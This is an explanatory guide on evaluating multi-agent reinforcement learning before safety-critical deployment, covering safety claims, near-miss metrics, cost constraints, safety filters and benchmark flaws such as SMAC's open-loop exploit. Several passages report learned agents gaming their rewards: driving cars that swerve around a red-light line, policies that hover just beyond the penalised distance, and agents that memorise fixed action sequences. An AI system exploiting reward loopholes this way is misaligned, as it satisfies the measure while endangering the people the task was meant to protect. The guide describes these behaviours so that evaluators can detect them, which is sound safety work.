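# How to evaluate multi-agent reinforcement learning before safety-critical use

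## What multi-agent reinforcement learning is and why testing it is hard

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a family of machine learning methods in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, where each agent's outcome depends on what the others do. An agent is anything that makes its own decisions, such as a drone, a car, or the controller of a traffic signal or a power grid's voltage regulator. MARL is appealing for systems with many machines because a single central controller would need fast, reliable links to all of them, and the number of combinations of actions it has to consider grows exponentially with the number of machines. But in many of these uses a bad decision can injure people or damage infrastructure, so someone has to judge beforehand whether the trained system is safe enough.

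Suppose a company flies ten delivery drones over one sector of a city. Once a second, each drone receives an observation, which includes its position, speed and battery level, plus whatever its radio has picked up about nearby drones. It responds with an action, such as climb, hold or turn left. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, in practice a neural network, and the company copies the same policy into all ten drones. During training, software scores what happens with a number called the reward. It adds points for a delivered parcel, deducts some for delay, and deducts many for coming too close to another aircraft.

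An episode is one hour of operation in the sector, and the return is the total reward over that hour. A training run starts from a network with random weights, plays many simulated episodes and adjusts the weights to increase the return. A number called the seed determines the run's random choices, so a different seed produces a different policy, which sometimes behaves differently. A frozen policy is one whose weights the company has fixed for use after training.

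### The formal model

Research on cooperative MARL, where all agents share one reward, mostly uses a model called the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it by nine items, written in a common notation as ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the invented drone fleet |
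| --- | --- | --- |
| I | the set of agents | ten drones |
| S | the possible true states of the world | every aircraft's position and speed, wind, batteries, parcels |
| Aᵢ | the actions open to agent i | climb, hold, turn left and so on |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the state and all agents' actions | flight physics, weather, everyone else's traffic |
| R | the shared reward for a state and a joint action | deliveries minus delays and close approaches |
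| Ωᵢ | the observations agent i can receive | own instruments and nearby radio reports |
| O | the probability of each set of observations | sensor error, lost radio messages |
| H | the number of steps in an episode | 3,600, one per second |
| γ | a discount between 0 and 1 on later rewards | 1, since the episode is finite |

No drone sees the true state. Each has only its history hᵢ, the record of its own past observations and actions, and its policy πᵢ maps that history to an action. The ten policies together are the joint policy π. The world then moves according to all ten actions at once, and the team receives one score. Training looks for the joint policy with the highest expected return:

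V(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

where sₜ is the state and aₜ the joint action at step t.

This notation has no separate symbol for safety or for other people's aircraft. A collision counts only through the reward R, as one term in an average. The behavior of other people's aircraft is part of the transition function T, so whoever built the simulator had to guess it.

Finding the best joint policy is infeasible except in toy problems. Amato calculates that four agents with four actions, five observations and ten steps have about 10 to the power of 23.5 million possible joint policies. Practical methods instead produce a policy that scores well, but they don't guarantee how it will behave in a given situation, so an evaluator has to find that out by testing.

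### How the agents learn

The usual arrangement is centralised training with decentralised execution, which the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) calls dominant in current research and applications. While the drones learn in the simulator, the training software may use information that no drone will have in flight, such as the true position of every aircraft or what the other nine are about to do. After training, each drone acts only on its own history.

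Four methods of this type recur in the evaluation literature.

- VDN (value decomposition networks) learns, for each agent, a score for every action, and trains the scores so that their sum approximates the value of the joint action to the team. After training, each agent takes the action with its own highest score.
- QMIX replaces the sum with a small network that mixes the scores, under the constraint that a higher score for one agent never lowers the team's. It covers more tasks than VDN, but it can fail where one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same instant.
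- MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) suits continuous actions such as a steering angle: each agent has its own policy, and a central "critic" network estimates the value of all the agents' actions together. Training shifts each policy in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.
- MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) also pairs local policies with a central critic, but it limits each update so that the new policy stays close to the old one. Amato describes it as the most widely used method with a central critic.

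Many projects add parameter sharing, in which all agents train and use one network. Agents may also learn by self-play, in which a policy trains with or against copies of itself. The invented fleet does both, so the only learned policy a drone encounters in training is its own.

### Why testing one agent is not enough

The number of joint situations grows rapidly with fleet size. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an evaluator sorts everything that can happen to one drone into 1,000 coarse situations, defined by 100 map squares, five headings and two battery levels. All of them can be simulated in an afternoon. Ten drones have 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, joint situations. Because all ten carry the same policy, swapping two drones does not create a new situation. This divides the count by about 3.6 million but still leaves roughly 3 × 10²³, which is too many to simulate. Testing the drones in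 pairs helps a little, but a pair never produces the case where dodging one neighbour puts a drone in the path of a third.

In *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy with four simulated cars and moved it to model cars on a laboratory track. With five cars on the track, collisions were so frequent that staff had to keep stepping in, and the team ran its evaluation with three. Changing the number of cars changed the traffic but not the format of each car's input, which covers a fixed number of neighbours. The observation is preliminary and the team did not isolate the cause, but a test with one car would not have revealed the problem.

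Agents may also rely on habits that only their training partners share. Suppose two of the invented drones meet head-on, both swerve to their own right, and pass safely. Swerving left would have worked just as well, and a training run from another seed might settle on left. If a drone from one run then meets a drone from the other, they swerve into each other's path. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings that agents trained together typically develop conventions that are efficient but arbitrary, and brittle with unfamiliar partners. Testing agents only with their training partners will never reveal this problem, however long the test, so evaluators use cross-play, which tests agents from separate training runs together.

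Copying one policy into every drone means there is only one network to examine and repair, but it also puts any flaw into all ten drones. If the policy mishandles a certain kind of wind shift, which crosses the whole sector once in 100 hours, all ten drones lose control in the same minute. In a fleet of ten different designs, each with an unrelated weakness that shows once in 100 hours, failures usually come singly, and the nine working drones can keep clear. Both fleets average one loss of control per ten hours of operation, so an evaluator who counts failures per drone-hour gets the same figure for both.

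Some evidence suggests that shared networks are also more fragile in another way. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments for *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and found that parameter sharing can hurt robustness, meaning performance during a disturbance. They measured average return, so the result does not show how many agents fail together.

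The last difficulty is that the fleet changes the traffic it meets. One drone avoiding a crowded corridor leaves the corridor as it was, but ten drones with the same policy may all take the same detour and crowd that instead. Other operators' drones will then reroute around them. An evaluator who replays last month's recorded traffic will miss these effects because the recorded traffic can't respond to the fleet.

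### Where such systems run in late 2026

Most of the work is still done in simulation. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) reports that the majority of reinforcement learning studies for connected devices and infrastructure have not reached physical deployment. It cites two surveys, covering uses such as power grids, traffic control and connected vehicles, that found deployment remains a major challenge. The label "real-world" can be misleading. Li and colleagues use it for four simulators, including ones for drone swarms, traffic signals and grid voltage control, which they based on real robots, real traffic and real grid data. Air traffic researchers also work in simulation, training agents to keep aircraft apart.

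Reinforcement learning controllers for traffic signals perform well in simulation, but they have well-known open problems. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports 11–32% less delay than a well-tuned conventional controller at one case-study intersection, but notes that researchers have not sufficiently evaluated how trained controllers cope with changing demand. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) identifies the same problem and a second one, which is getting a controller to work on a new road network without training it from scratch.

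Signals that newspapers call "AI traffic lights" operate on real streets, but they are weak evidence about MARL. US DOT's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) covers a pilot at a single intersection, where the software simulates oncoming traffic up to ten times a second and picks from a list of permitted signal plans. In Beijing, the mapping company Amap advises the traffic police on signal timing in a scheme covering nearly 100 junctions, according to Beijing Daily's *“车等灯”变“灯看车” “云控红绿灯”落地近百个路口* (2026). Neither account mentions agents that learned together.

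Most physical trials of learned multi-vehicle control have been small. Beerwerth and colleagues drove their three 1:18-scale model cars for 18 seconds at a time. The cars collided with one another 0.37 times per 100 metres in the training simulator, 2.10 times in a more detailed simulation of the laboratory, and 4.49 times on the real track. The last two figures are the fair comparison, because both used the same low-level controller and the training simulator did not. The collision rate roughly doubled from the detailed simulation to the real track, although the rates varied widely from run to run. In November 2022, a team put learned controllers on 100 full-size vehicles on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, to smooth traffic. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this the largest field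 test of its kind.

The clearest case of real-world use is on the same road, Interstate 24. Since 8 March 2024, 67 controllers have set the variable speed limits along 17 miles of it, all using one policy trained with MAPPO. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the steps to deployment in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning…*. They trained eight agents on a simulated seven-mile stretch, then tested the policy with 34 agents on a simulated copy of the westbound road. They added fixed rules that block or correct unacceptable limits, such as a drop of more than 10 miles per hour from one sign to the next. Next they fed the software live sensor data without letting it control the signs, and revised the rules until the output looked right. That stage could expose odd decisions, but no driver saw the limits, so only the live system could show their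 effect on traffic.

In its first six months, the system made about 35 million decisions. The learned policy was in control up to 98% of the time, and the fixed rules overrode it for the rest. CPS-VO, a research network for computer-controlled physical systems, reported in *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* that the system had made 70 million decisions by the end of its first year.

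Zhang and colleagues gave a preliminary estimate of 26% fewer crashes relative to traffic. US DOT's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) reports that a later evaluation, with a year and a half of data, found a 14% reduction in crashes. Both are before-and-after comparisons of the whole installation, including the signs and fixed rules, so neither shows how much the learned policy contributed. Setting speed limits is also more forgiving than flying delivery drones, because drivers can still see the road and brake if the system chooses a bad limit, whereas a drone has no driver.

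### Judging a method and judging a frozen policy

Evaluators of MARL ask two questions that are easy to confuse: whether one training method is better than another, and whether a particular frozen policy, the set of weights a company wants to deploy, is safe enough for its intended use.

The answers can be far apart. Suppose the drone company trains five policies with method A and five with method B, then counts near mid-air collisions per 1,000 simulated hours. Method A's policies have 1, 1, 2, 1 and 30, an average of 7. Method B's have 8, 8, 9, 8 and 9, an average of 8.4. Method A has the lower average, and four of its five policies are far better than any of method B's. But if the company deploys the fifth, it will be using the worst of the ten.

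When comparing training methods, the sample size is the number of training runs, because each run is one draw from what the method can produce. Testing a single policy for another ten thousand hours adds almost nothing to the comparison. Those hours are what matter for a decision about one frozen policy, and the average performance of policies from other runs is then nearly irrelevant. Comparing training methods therefore requires different statistics from estimating how often a single trained system fails.

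Published results often mix evidence about a training method with evidence about a single trained policy. Beerwerth and colleagues average the collision rate in each environment over 27 runs, made up of three trained policies, three starting layouts and three repetitions. That average is a sensible summary of what their method tends to produce, though it rests on only three policies. It does not give the collision rate of any one policy that somebody might deploy. On Interstate 24, a single policy made tens of millions of decisions. These provide a good deal of evidence about that policy on that road, but very little about what MAPPO would produce if the team trained it again. Retraining, even with the same code and a new seed, would produce a new frozen policy with no service record.

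## Stating the safety claim and choosing what to measure

An evaluator cannot test whether a fleet "is safe" until someone says what result would count against it. A testable claim names the system under test (everything the operator will field), the operating domain (the conditions in which the operator may use it), a safety event, a tolerated rate for that event, and the confidence that the evidence must reach. A safety event is an outcome that the evaluator defines in advance as harmful or nearly so. For the invented drone fleet, the claim might read:

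> Ten drones run policy version 12 with their radio links, a collision-avoidance filter and one human supervisor. They have less than one near mid-air collision per 1,000 hours of fleet operation, with 95% confidence, while delivering at least 90% of parcels on time. This holds in the eastern sector by day, in wind up to 10 metres per second, with at most six other aircraft an hour and at most one failed radio.

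Small changes in the claim's wording change the test. Ten drones log 10,000 drone-hours in 1,000 hours of fleet operation, so if the wording were only "per 1,000 hours", the company could count drone-hours and allow itself ten times as many events. Under the phrase "at most one failed radio", the evaluator must test with a radio out, and the operator must land the fleet when a second one fails. The number of drones also matters, as the trial with model cars showed.

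The 95% means that the drones would pass at most one time in 20 if their true rate were one per 1,000 hours or worse. Meeting this standard takes thousands of hours of testing. The claim includes a delivery target, which is not a safety requirement, because otherwise ten drones that never took off would pass.

### Near misses as a stand-in for collisions

Collisions are usually too rare to count, so aviation also counts the steps that lead up to one.

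- A conflict exists when two aircraft will come too close unless one of them changes course, height or speed.
- A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft are closer than both the horizontal and the vertical minimum. Keeping to either minimum is enough, as *Loss of Separation* explains. The distances can be large: FAA's *Chapter 5. Radar*, from the US regulator's rules for controllers, requires 5 miles sideways in some cases.
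- A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. This is the definition from collision-avoidance standards that SKYbrary's *NMAC* (2022) gives.
- A mid-air collision is contact between two aircraft in flight, according to SKYbrary's *Midair Collision* (2025).

The names are less reliable than the distances because, according to SKYbrary, people in the US also use "near mid-air collision" for close calls that don't necessarily meet the 500-by-100-foot definition. The distances also have to suit the aircraft. Two parcel drones can pass 100 feet apart without much danger, and *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) uses collision risk to derive a separate definition for small drones. The invented claim could use 15 metres horizontally and 5 metres vertically.

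Near misses can give an evaluator far more to analyse than collisions alone. General Aviation News' *Researchers study near misses between airplanes and drones* (2023) describes a study of three years of traffic around Dallas-Fort Worth airport. Among nearly 460,000 drone flights, the researchers found 24 cases of a drone within 500 feet of a piloted aircraft, or about one in 19,000. Most were within 1.5 miles of a runway's approach or departure zone, so the researchers recommended longer no-drone zones at the ends of high-risk runways.

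But near misses only predict collisions if a fairly steady share of them ends in one. If one in 50 of the fleet's near misses becomes a collision, the claim allows one collision per 50,000 hours, which is about 11 years of flying 12 hours a day. Suppose the company then adds a filter that resolves the easy encounters and fails on the hard ones. Near misses fall from 100 to 10 while collisions stay at two. An evaluator who counted only near misses would conclude that the fleet had become ten times safer, when it is as dangerous as before. The evaluator therefore has to re-estimate the share after any change to the policy or filter, for instance in simulations of deliberately difficult encounters.

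A policy can also learn to stay just outside the distance at which it is penalised. If the reward deducts points for passing within 15 metres, training may produce drones that pass at 16, where a gust can still push them together. Recording the closest distance in every encounter would reveal this behaviour, which a count of near misses would not show.

Events further from a collision happen more often, but they can be a more misleading measure of safety. In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) simulated eight air taxis merging into one corridor towards San Francisco, with 25 episodes for each of three training methods. They counted a "near collision" whenever two aircraft were under 1,500 feet apart, which is closer to what air traffic control calls a loss of separation. They had to choose this distance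 themselves because air taxis have no agreed standard, and published values range from 500 to 2,200 feet. They counted a "conflict" when several aircraft were within a wider range. An evaluator who looked only at conflicts would have chosen the method with no safety measures in training, which had the fewest (2.4%, against 3.2% for the team's own method). That method also had the most near collisions (0.055% of the recorded data, against 0.021% for the team's own method).

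### Why a limit on average cost is not a safety guarantee

Much of the research on safe MARL works with costs instead of event rates. In constrained MARL, the simulator charges the team a cost cₜ at each step, for example for a close approach, and training looks for the joint policy π with the highest expected return whose expected total cost stays within a budget d:

J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

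*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) describes the usual way to train under such a limit. The software maximises the return minus λ(J_C − d), where J_C is the average cost, d is the limit and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If J_C is above d, λ rises, which pushes the policy towards lower cost. λ falls when J_C is below d, so nothing in this procedure pushes the cost far below the limit.

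The limit applies to the average cost, so a policy can pass despite a rare, severe accident. Suppose d is 25. If 99 of 100 episodes have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 2,000 because four drones collide, the average is 20 and the policy passes. A policy that incurs a cost of 26 in every episode, all from slight, harmless violations of the minimum distance, fails. Even the average is controlled only approximately. Zheng and colleagues point out that one standard method bounds the cost in theory, but that sampling error and approximations in practice leave no guarantee for individual episodes.

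How designers aggregate the cost also matters. SafeDiSTL defines an episode's cost as the depth of its worst violation, so shallow violations in the same episode can't obscure a deep one, but the budget still applies to the average over episodes.

One alternative is to limit the average cost of the worst episodes, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). At the 5% level, the evaluator averages the costs of the worst 5% of episodes. In the example, the worst five episodes have costs of 2,000, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 400, so the policy fails a limit of 25.

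CVaR works only if the tail is narrow enough for the hazard. If the same disaster happens once in 10,000 episodes, the worst 5% contains 500 episodes, their average is 4, and the policy passes again. Narrowing the tail to 0.01% would catch the disaster, but CVaR would then be calculated from only one episode. For rare, catastrophic events, it is simpler to define the event and limit its rate, as the drone claim does.

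### Counting violations

Researchers often report safety by counting violations, and three papers from 2026 do so in different ways. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of agents that stay safe for a whole episode. *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of episodes, out of 100 by default, that contain any violation. Zheng and colleagues (2026) also count whole episodes, and they add safe success, the share of episodes in which the team avoids violations and completes its task. Choi and colleagues use a fourth measure, a share of recorded data.

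Suppose the drone evaluator runs 500 one-hour episodes. In 20 of them, two drones collide after flying closer together than the minimum distance for two seconds. The fleet meets its delivery target in 450 of the other 480.

| Measure | Similar to the measure in | Result for the invented fleet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of time with all drones far enough apart | Choi and colleagues | 99.998% |
| Share of drones safe for the whole episode | Guo and colleagues | 99.2% (4,960 of 5,000) |
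| Share of episodes without a collision | Wang and colleagues | 96% (480 of 500) |
| Share of episodes without a collision and with the target met | Zheng and colleagues | 90% (450 of 500) |
| Collisions per hour of fleet operation | the invented claim's unit | one per 25 hours |

All five rows describe the same flights. A fleet that has a collision every 25 hours is far from safe enough to fly, but that is hard to tell from the 99.2% figure.

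Converting the per-drone figure into a per-episode figure requires knowing how the failures cluster. The 40 unsafe drones here came in pairs, which made 4% of episodes unsafe. If each had hit a building alone in a different episode, 8% of episodes would have been unsafe, and if they had failed ten at a time, 0.8% would have been. The two figures can differ more in larger fleets. The per-episode figure also counts an episode with one collision the same as an episode with five.

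"Violation" can also mean different things within one paper. Wang and colleagues assign a cost for overlapping an obstacle in their particle simulations, but for coming within a set distance of a wall in a running-robot task. A table of violation rates alone doesn't show whether the rates measure contact or proximity.

The results in *SafeDiSTL* show why return is a poor guide to safety, and why safety and task success need a joint figure. In one test, three agents push a package past an obstacle without letting it touch. These are averages over six training runs, with 500 test episodes each:

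| Method | Return | Reached goal | No contact | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAPPO, no constraint | 133.7 | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian, shared cost | 105.5 | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| SafeDiSTL | 125.8 | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

SafeDiSTL's return is only 6% below that of unconstrained MAPPO, but it avoids contact about eight times as often. An evaluator who compared only returns would choose MAPPO, which hits the obstacle in nine out of ten episodes. Some attacks also raise a team's safety cost while its reward holds steady, so neither measure can substitute for the other. The share of episodes that both reach the goal and avoid contact can't be calculated from the separate rates either. If the two outcomes were independent, MAPPO-Lagrangian would achieve both in about 11% of episodes. It achieved both in 7%, presumably because the package didn't get far in many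 of its safe episodes.

Zheng and colleagues report that their method achieved 1.6 to 5.1 times the safe success rate of the constrained baselines on the package task. The 1.6 comes from the version with three obstacles, where safe success rose from 2.2% to 3.5%. A safety claim needs the absolute rate, because even after this improvement the agents failed, touched an obstacle or both in more than 96% of episodes.

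### Hazards that the reward leaves out

The evaluator should define safety events independently of the training reward, because a policy can score well in ways that the reward's designers did not foresee. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving policies by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them on real roads. They then tested the policies in CARLA, a driving simulator with its own traffic rules, and watched recordings of the failures.

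Their training simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane entering the intersection and deducts reward from a car that crosses it. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane. In about 16% of 110 red-light violations, the car had swung into the oncoming lane and driven around the line. In the rest, the car had crossed the line before the light turned red, which the training rule allows, but CARLA counts a violation if the car is not yet fully inside the intersection. A count of red-light violations alone would not have separated the cars that drove around the line from those that followed the training rule but broke CARLA's.

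The loophole did not make the exploit inevitable. Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system, committed very few such violations, although Sisask and colleagues believe its traffic-light reward was very similar. An evaluator has to watch what the policy does, because reading the reward function isn't enough to tell whether the policy will exploit a loophole.

The policy received no reward for stopping at stop signs. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and the team treated them all as yield signs. In 62% of 117 stop-sign violations, there was no other vehicle the car needed to deal with. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

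A further test shows how a collision count can miss a hazard. The team built 63 scenarios in which a car on a main road and a car from a side road would collide if neither slowed down. Both cars ran the learned policy, and they never collided. But in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way, although it had priority. When the team hid the stop lines from the cars, the outcome changed in only one scenario, so there is no evidence that the policy used the lines. The cars had learned to work out between themselves which would go first. Human drivers on either road would expect the main-road car to go first. A claim about mixed traffic therefore needs to include right-of-way violations among its safety events, even if no test ends in a collision.

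The drone company could make a similar mistake. Suppose its reward deducts points for approaching any aircraft whose radio signal the drone receives. A policy could then score better by flying the drone behind tall buildings, where it receives fewer signals. The evaluator should instead count near misses from the true positions of all aircraft in the simulator.

### Safety filters are part of the system

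A safety filter is software that checks each action the policy chooses and changes any that look dangerous. A shield is a filter that engineers derive from a formal safety rule, and it often blocks unsafe actions before the policy can choose them. Some developers test the policy and the filter separately, but only their combined behavior affects passengers and bystanders.

Guo and colleagues measured how much their safety filter and a learned planner each contributed in a simulated drone task. A simple controller that steers towards the goal kept 74.4% of drones safe. Adding the filter raised that to 99.6%, but only 42.9% of drones both stayed safe and reached their goals. With the learned planner added as well, 99.8% stayed safe and 93.7% also reached their goals. Most of the safety gain therefore came from the filter, while the planner mainly helped drones reach their goals. The comparison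 did not include the learned planner without the filter, so it does not show what would happen if the filter failed in flight. An evaluator should test that case and log how often the filter intervenes during normal operation.

A mathematical proof about the filter does not replace the test. Guo and colleagues prove that their drones never collide if, among other conditions, all of them start in a safe state and use the filter. The proof assumes continuous time, but real controllers act at intervals, see only part of their surroundings and track a limited number of neighbours. The team attributes its remaining violations, under 2%, to these differences. That is an excellent result for a research prototype, but it falls far short of one near miss in 1,000 hours.

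### When several aircraft meet

Many filters handle aircraft in pairs. The one in Choi and colleagues starts from the closest distance that two aircraft would reach if both did their best to stay apart:

V(s) = max over both aircraft's actions of [ min over time of the distance between them ]

where s is their relative position, heading and speeds. If V(s) is at least the required distance, the pair can still avoid each other. The filter makes the smallest change to the policy's chosen actions that keeps the pair in such a state.

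Three aircraft can come too close even when each pair, taken alone, could keep its distance. Choi and colleagues give an example in which three air taxis all try to avoid one another but fail, because a turn away from one leads towards another. They can't stop and wait because they need to fly at 60 knots or more for their wings to hold them up. Control engineers call such a state a leaky corner. Finding every leaky corner is computationally intractable.

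A test with too few aircraft may never reach the situations where a safety filter fails. Choi and colleagues also tested a conventional pairwise filter on simulated quadrotors. With four quadrotors, there were no near collisions. With eight, starting in two facing lines, 8.8% of the recorded data were near collisions. The starting layout also changed, so crowding may not explain all of the rise, but testing only four quadrotors would not have revealed the problem.

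Their own method adds a penalty in training when more than one other aircraft is nearby, so that the policy learns to avoid crowds. With eight drones, it had no near collisions. In a harder simulation with 16 air taxis at an intersection, near collisions made up 0.056% of the data, about the same as for a policy trained with no safety measures (0.058%). A policy trained with the filter but without the penalty did worse than both, at 0.129%. Their safety guarantee covers only pairs of aircraft. In a crowd, safety depends on the learned policy keeping aircraft apart before the filter has to act, so testing the filter alone cannot show whether the fleet is safe.

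Filters can also delay traffic. When the team flew three small drones through two shared waypoints, the filter kept one away from the others, so that drone missed a waypoint and had to come round again. The flight took 25.3 seconds, compared with 13.0 seconds using the team's own method. In a busy sector, each extra pass puts a drone back into traffic.

Shields that work independently on each agent have a related problem. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1. For the drones, let 1 mean entering a narrow gap between two towers and 0 mean waiting. If each drone's shield permits only actions that are safe whatever the other drone does, both drones must wait forever. In three of the paper's six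 test environments, no workable set of independent shields existed for the chosen safety rule.

Adalat and colleagues solve this with a contract in which one drone's shield guarantees that its drone will wait, so the other's shield can let its own drone through. They check all the guarantees together before training and prove that agents that keep to them stay safe. The proof covers only agents that carry these shields. Another operator's drone provides no such guarantee, so the company must either keep such drones out of the operating domain or test what happens when one flies into the gap.

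## Choosing benchmarks and checking what they test

To test a claim like the drone company's, an evaluator needs simulated tasks. Many researchers take theirs from a benchmark, a shared set of tasks and scoring rules that lets teams compare training methods. A high score is useful evidence about safety only if earning it requires the abilities that agents will need in service. The most popular benchmark in cooperative MARL was almost four years old when researchers showed that agents could win many of its tasks without observing anything.

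### How StarCraft became the standard test

Until 2019, most papers on cooperative MARL used one-off toy problems, which made their results hard to compare. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a common set of tasks built on battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each learned agent controls one unit and sees only what is near it, while the game's scripted AI controls the enemy army. On the map 3s_vs_5z, for example, three long-range units have to lure five enemies into chasing them while staying far enough away to avoid most of the damage. The score is the win rate, and running out of time counts as a defeat.

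SMAC spread quickly. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) examined 75 papers and found that only the Multi-Agent Particle Environment (MPE), a set of simple tasks with moving dots, rivalled SMAC in use. Many papers tested on a single benchmark. The team also tracked the best published win rate for each year on 14 popular SMAC maps. By 2021, it was at or close to 100% on most maps and still around 80–90% on only a few.

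Researchers still use these maps in 2026. *STAIRS-Former* (2026) uses SMAC as its primary benchmark and calls it a standard testbed, and *MASTARS* (2026) reports 100% win rates on 3m and 8m. Some maps remain difficult. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, *GRASP* (2026) reports average win rates of 78% for its own method and 62% for MAPPO. But each average covers only three training runs, with standard deviations of about 35 percentage points, so other seeds could easily reverse the order.

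### Winning without looking

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) found a more serious problem with SMAC than high scores. Every battle on a given map starts with the same units in the same positions. If nothing in a task is random, some fixed sequence of actions does as well as any policy, because the same actions always lead to the same situations. A policy that plays back such a sequence is called open-loop, and one that responds to its observations is called closed-loop.

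The team trained open-loop agents that received only their own identity number and the current time step. With MAPPO, these agents did as well as normal ones on several maps, including 2s3z and 3s5z. On others, such as 8m_vs_9m, they did clearly worse but still won often. At least one of MAPPO and QMIX produced a good open-loop policy on all but four maps. In a second experiment, the team tried to predict QMIX's estimates of how good each joint action was from the time step alone. The error was below 10% in all but two scenarios.

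An equivalent test for the hypothetical drones would repeat the same parcels, wind and traffic every hour. A fleet could score perfectly by flying a memorised timetable, but later collide with an aircraft that arrived a minute late.

SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues' replacement for SMAC, randomizes each army's composition and starting positions in every battle. It also uses each unit type's true sight and attack ranges, whereas SMAC used the same ranges for all units. After ten million training steps, the open-loop agents had not learned a good policy on any map. Normal methods also struggled, particularly when 20 agents faced 23 enemies.

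A harder variant hides each enemy from every agent except the first to spot it. QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving several maps when every agent could see the enemies in its range, but had modest success when only the first to spot an enemy could see it. Drones face a similar problem when a building blocks one drone's view of an aircraft that another can see.

SMACv2 is a better test of whether agents respond to what they observe, but it generates training and test battles with the same probabilities, and the opponent is still the game's scripted software. *HLSMAC* (2025) notes that algorithms can exploit particular weaknesses in such static opponents, and describes SMAC-Hard, a variant that picks the opponent's strategy at random. Results also depend on the measure used. On SMACv2, *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*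 (2026) found that its method had a slightly higher return than QMIX but a similar win rate. It argues that return is the better measure because the methods maximise it, which may be reasonable for comparing learning algorithms but not for evaluating safety.

### How the choice of maps can change the winner

SMAC's software includes 23 maps, and researchers can choose which ones to use in a paper. Gorsane and colleagues showed that this choice can change the result of a comparison. They reanalysed data that Samvelyan and colleagues had published, with five training runs per method on each of 14 maps. Across all 14, QMIX performed better than VDN and needed less training, as the original paper had claimed. Gorsane and colleagues then selected two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a common mix in published papers. On those six, the difference in performance disappeared, and VDN needed less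 training than QMIX.

Only the selection of maps had changed. The six maps include three of the four on which Ellis and colleagues could not train a good open-loop policy, so they were not trivial. A map helps to separate two methods only if one of them wins it noticeably more often. If both nearly always win or nearly always lose, including the map brings the overall comparison closer to a tie.

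There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps from 14, so an author who chooses after seeing the results can easily find a favourable set, perhaps without intending to. The number of maps also varies widely between papers. *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* (2025) lists six earlier methods whose papers used between four and 11 maps, and itself uses nearly 20. The drone company can avoid the problem by fixing its list of scenarios before training and reporting results on all of them.

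### An audit of 37 scenarios

Tessera and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of check to 37 scenarios from seven benchmark suites. They tested whether success requires agents to remember what they can no longer see and to coordinate using information that only some of them have, which are the abilities the Dec-POMDP model is meant to capture.

They trained agents with MAPPO and with IPPO, a similar method in which each agent has its own critic. For each method, they trained some policies with memory (recurrent networks) and some without (feed-forward networks, which respond only to the current observation). They used ten seeds, tuned the settings for each scenario, and paired policies that shared a scenario, method and seed. The memory-reactive gap is the difference in return within a pair:

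Δ = J(policy with memory) − J(policy without memory)

The team used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the gaps in each scenario were more than luck. The test ranks the gaps by size, ignoring their signs, and then checks whether the ranks of the positive gaps add up to more than chance would explain. If memory made no difference, the probability that all of ten pairs would favour it is 1 in 1,024. The team counted a result as significant if the probability of one at least as strong arising by chance was below 5%. About two of the 37 scenarios would pass that threshold even if memory never helped.

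A higher return could also come from an easier training process, so the team checked whether the policies used their memory. Their measure is the share of uncertainty about an agent's action that its history removes:

history relevance = [U(a | o) − U(a | o, h)] / U(a | o)

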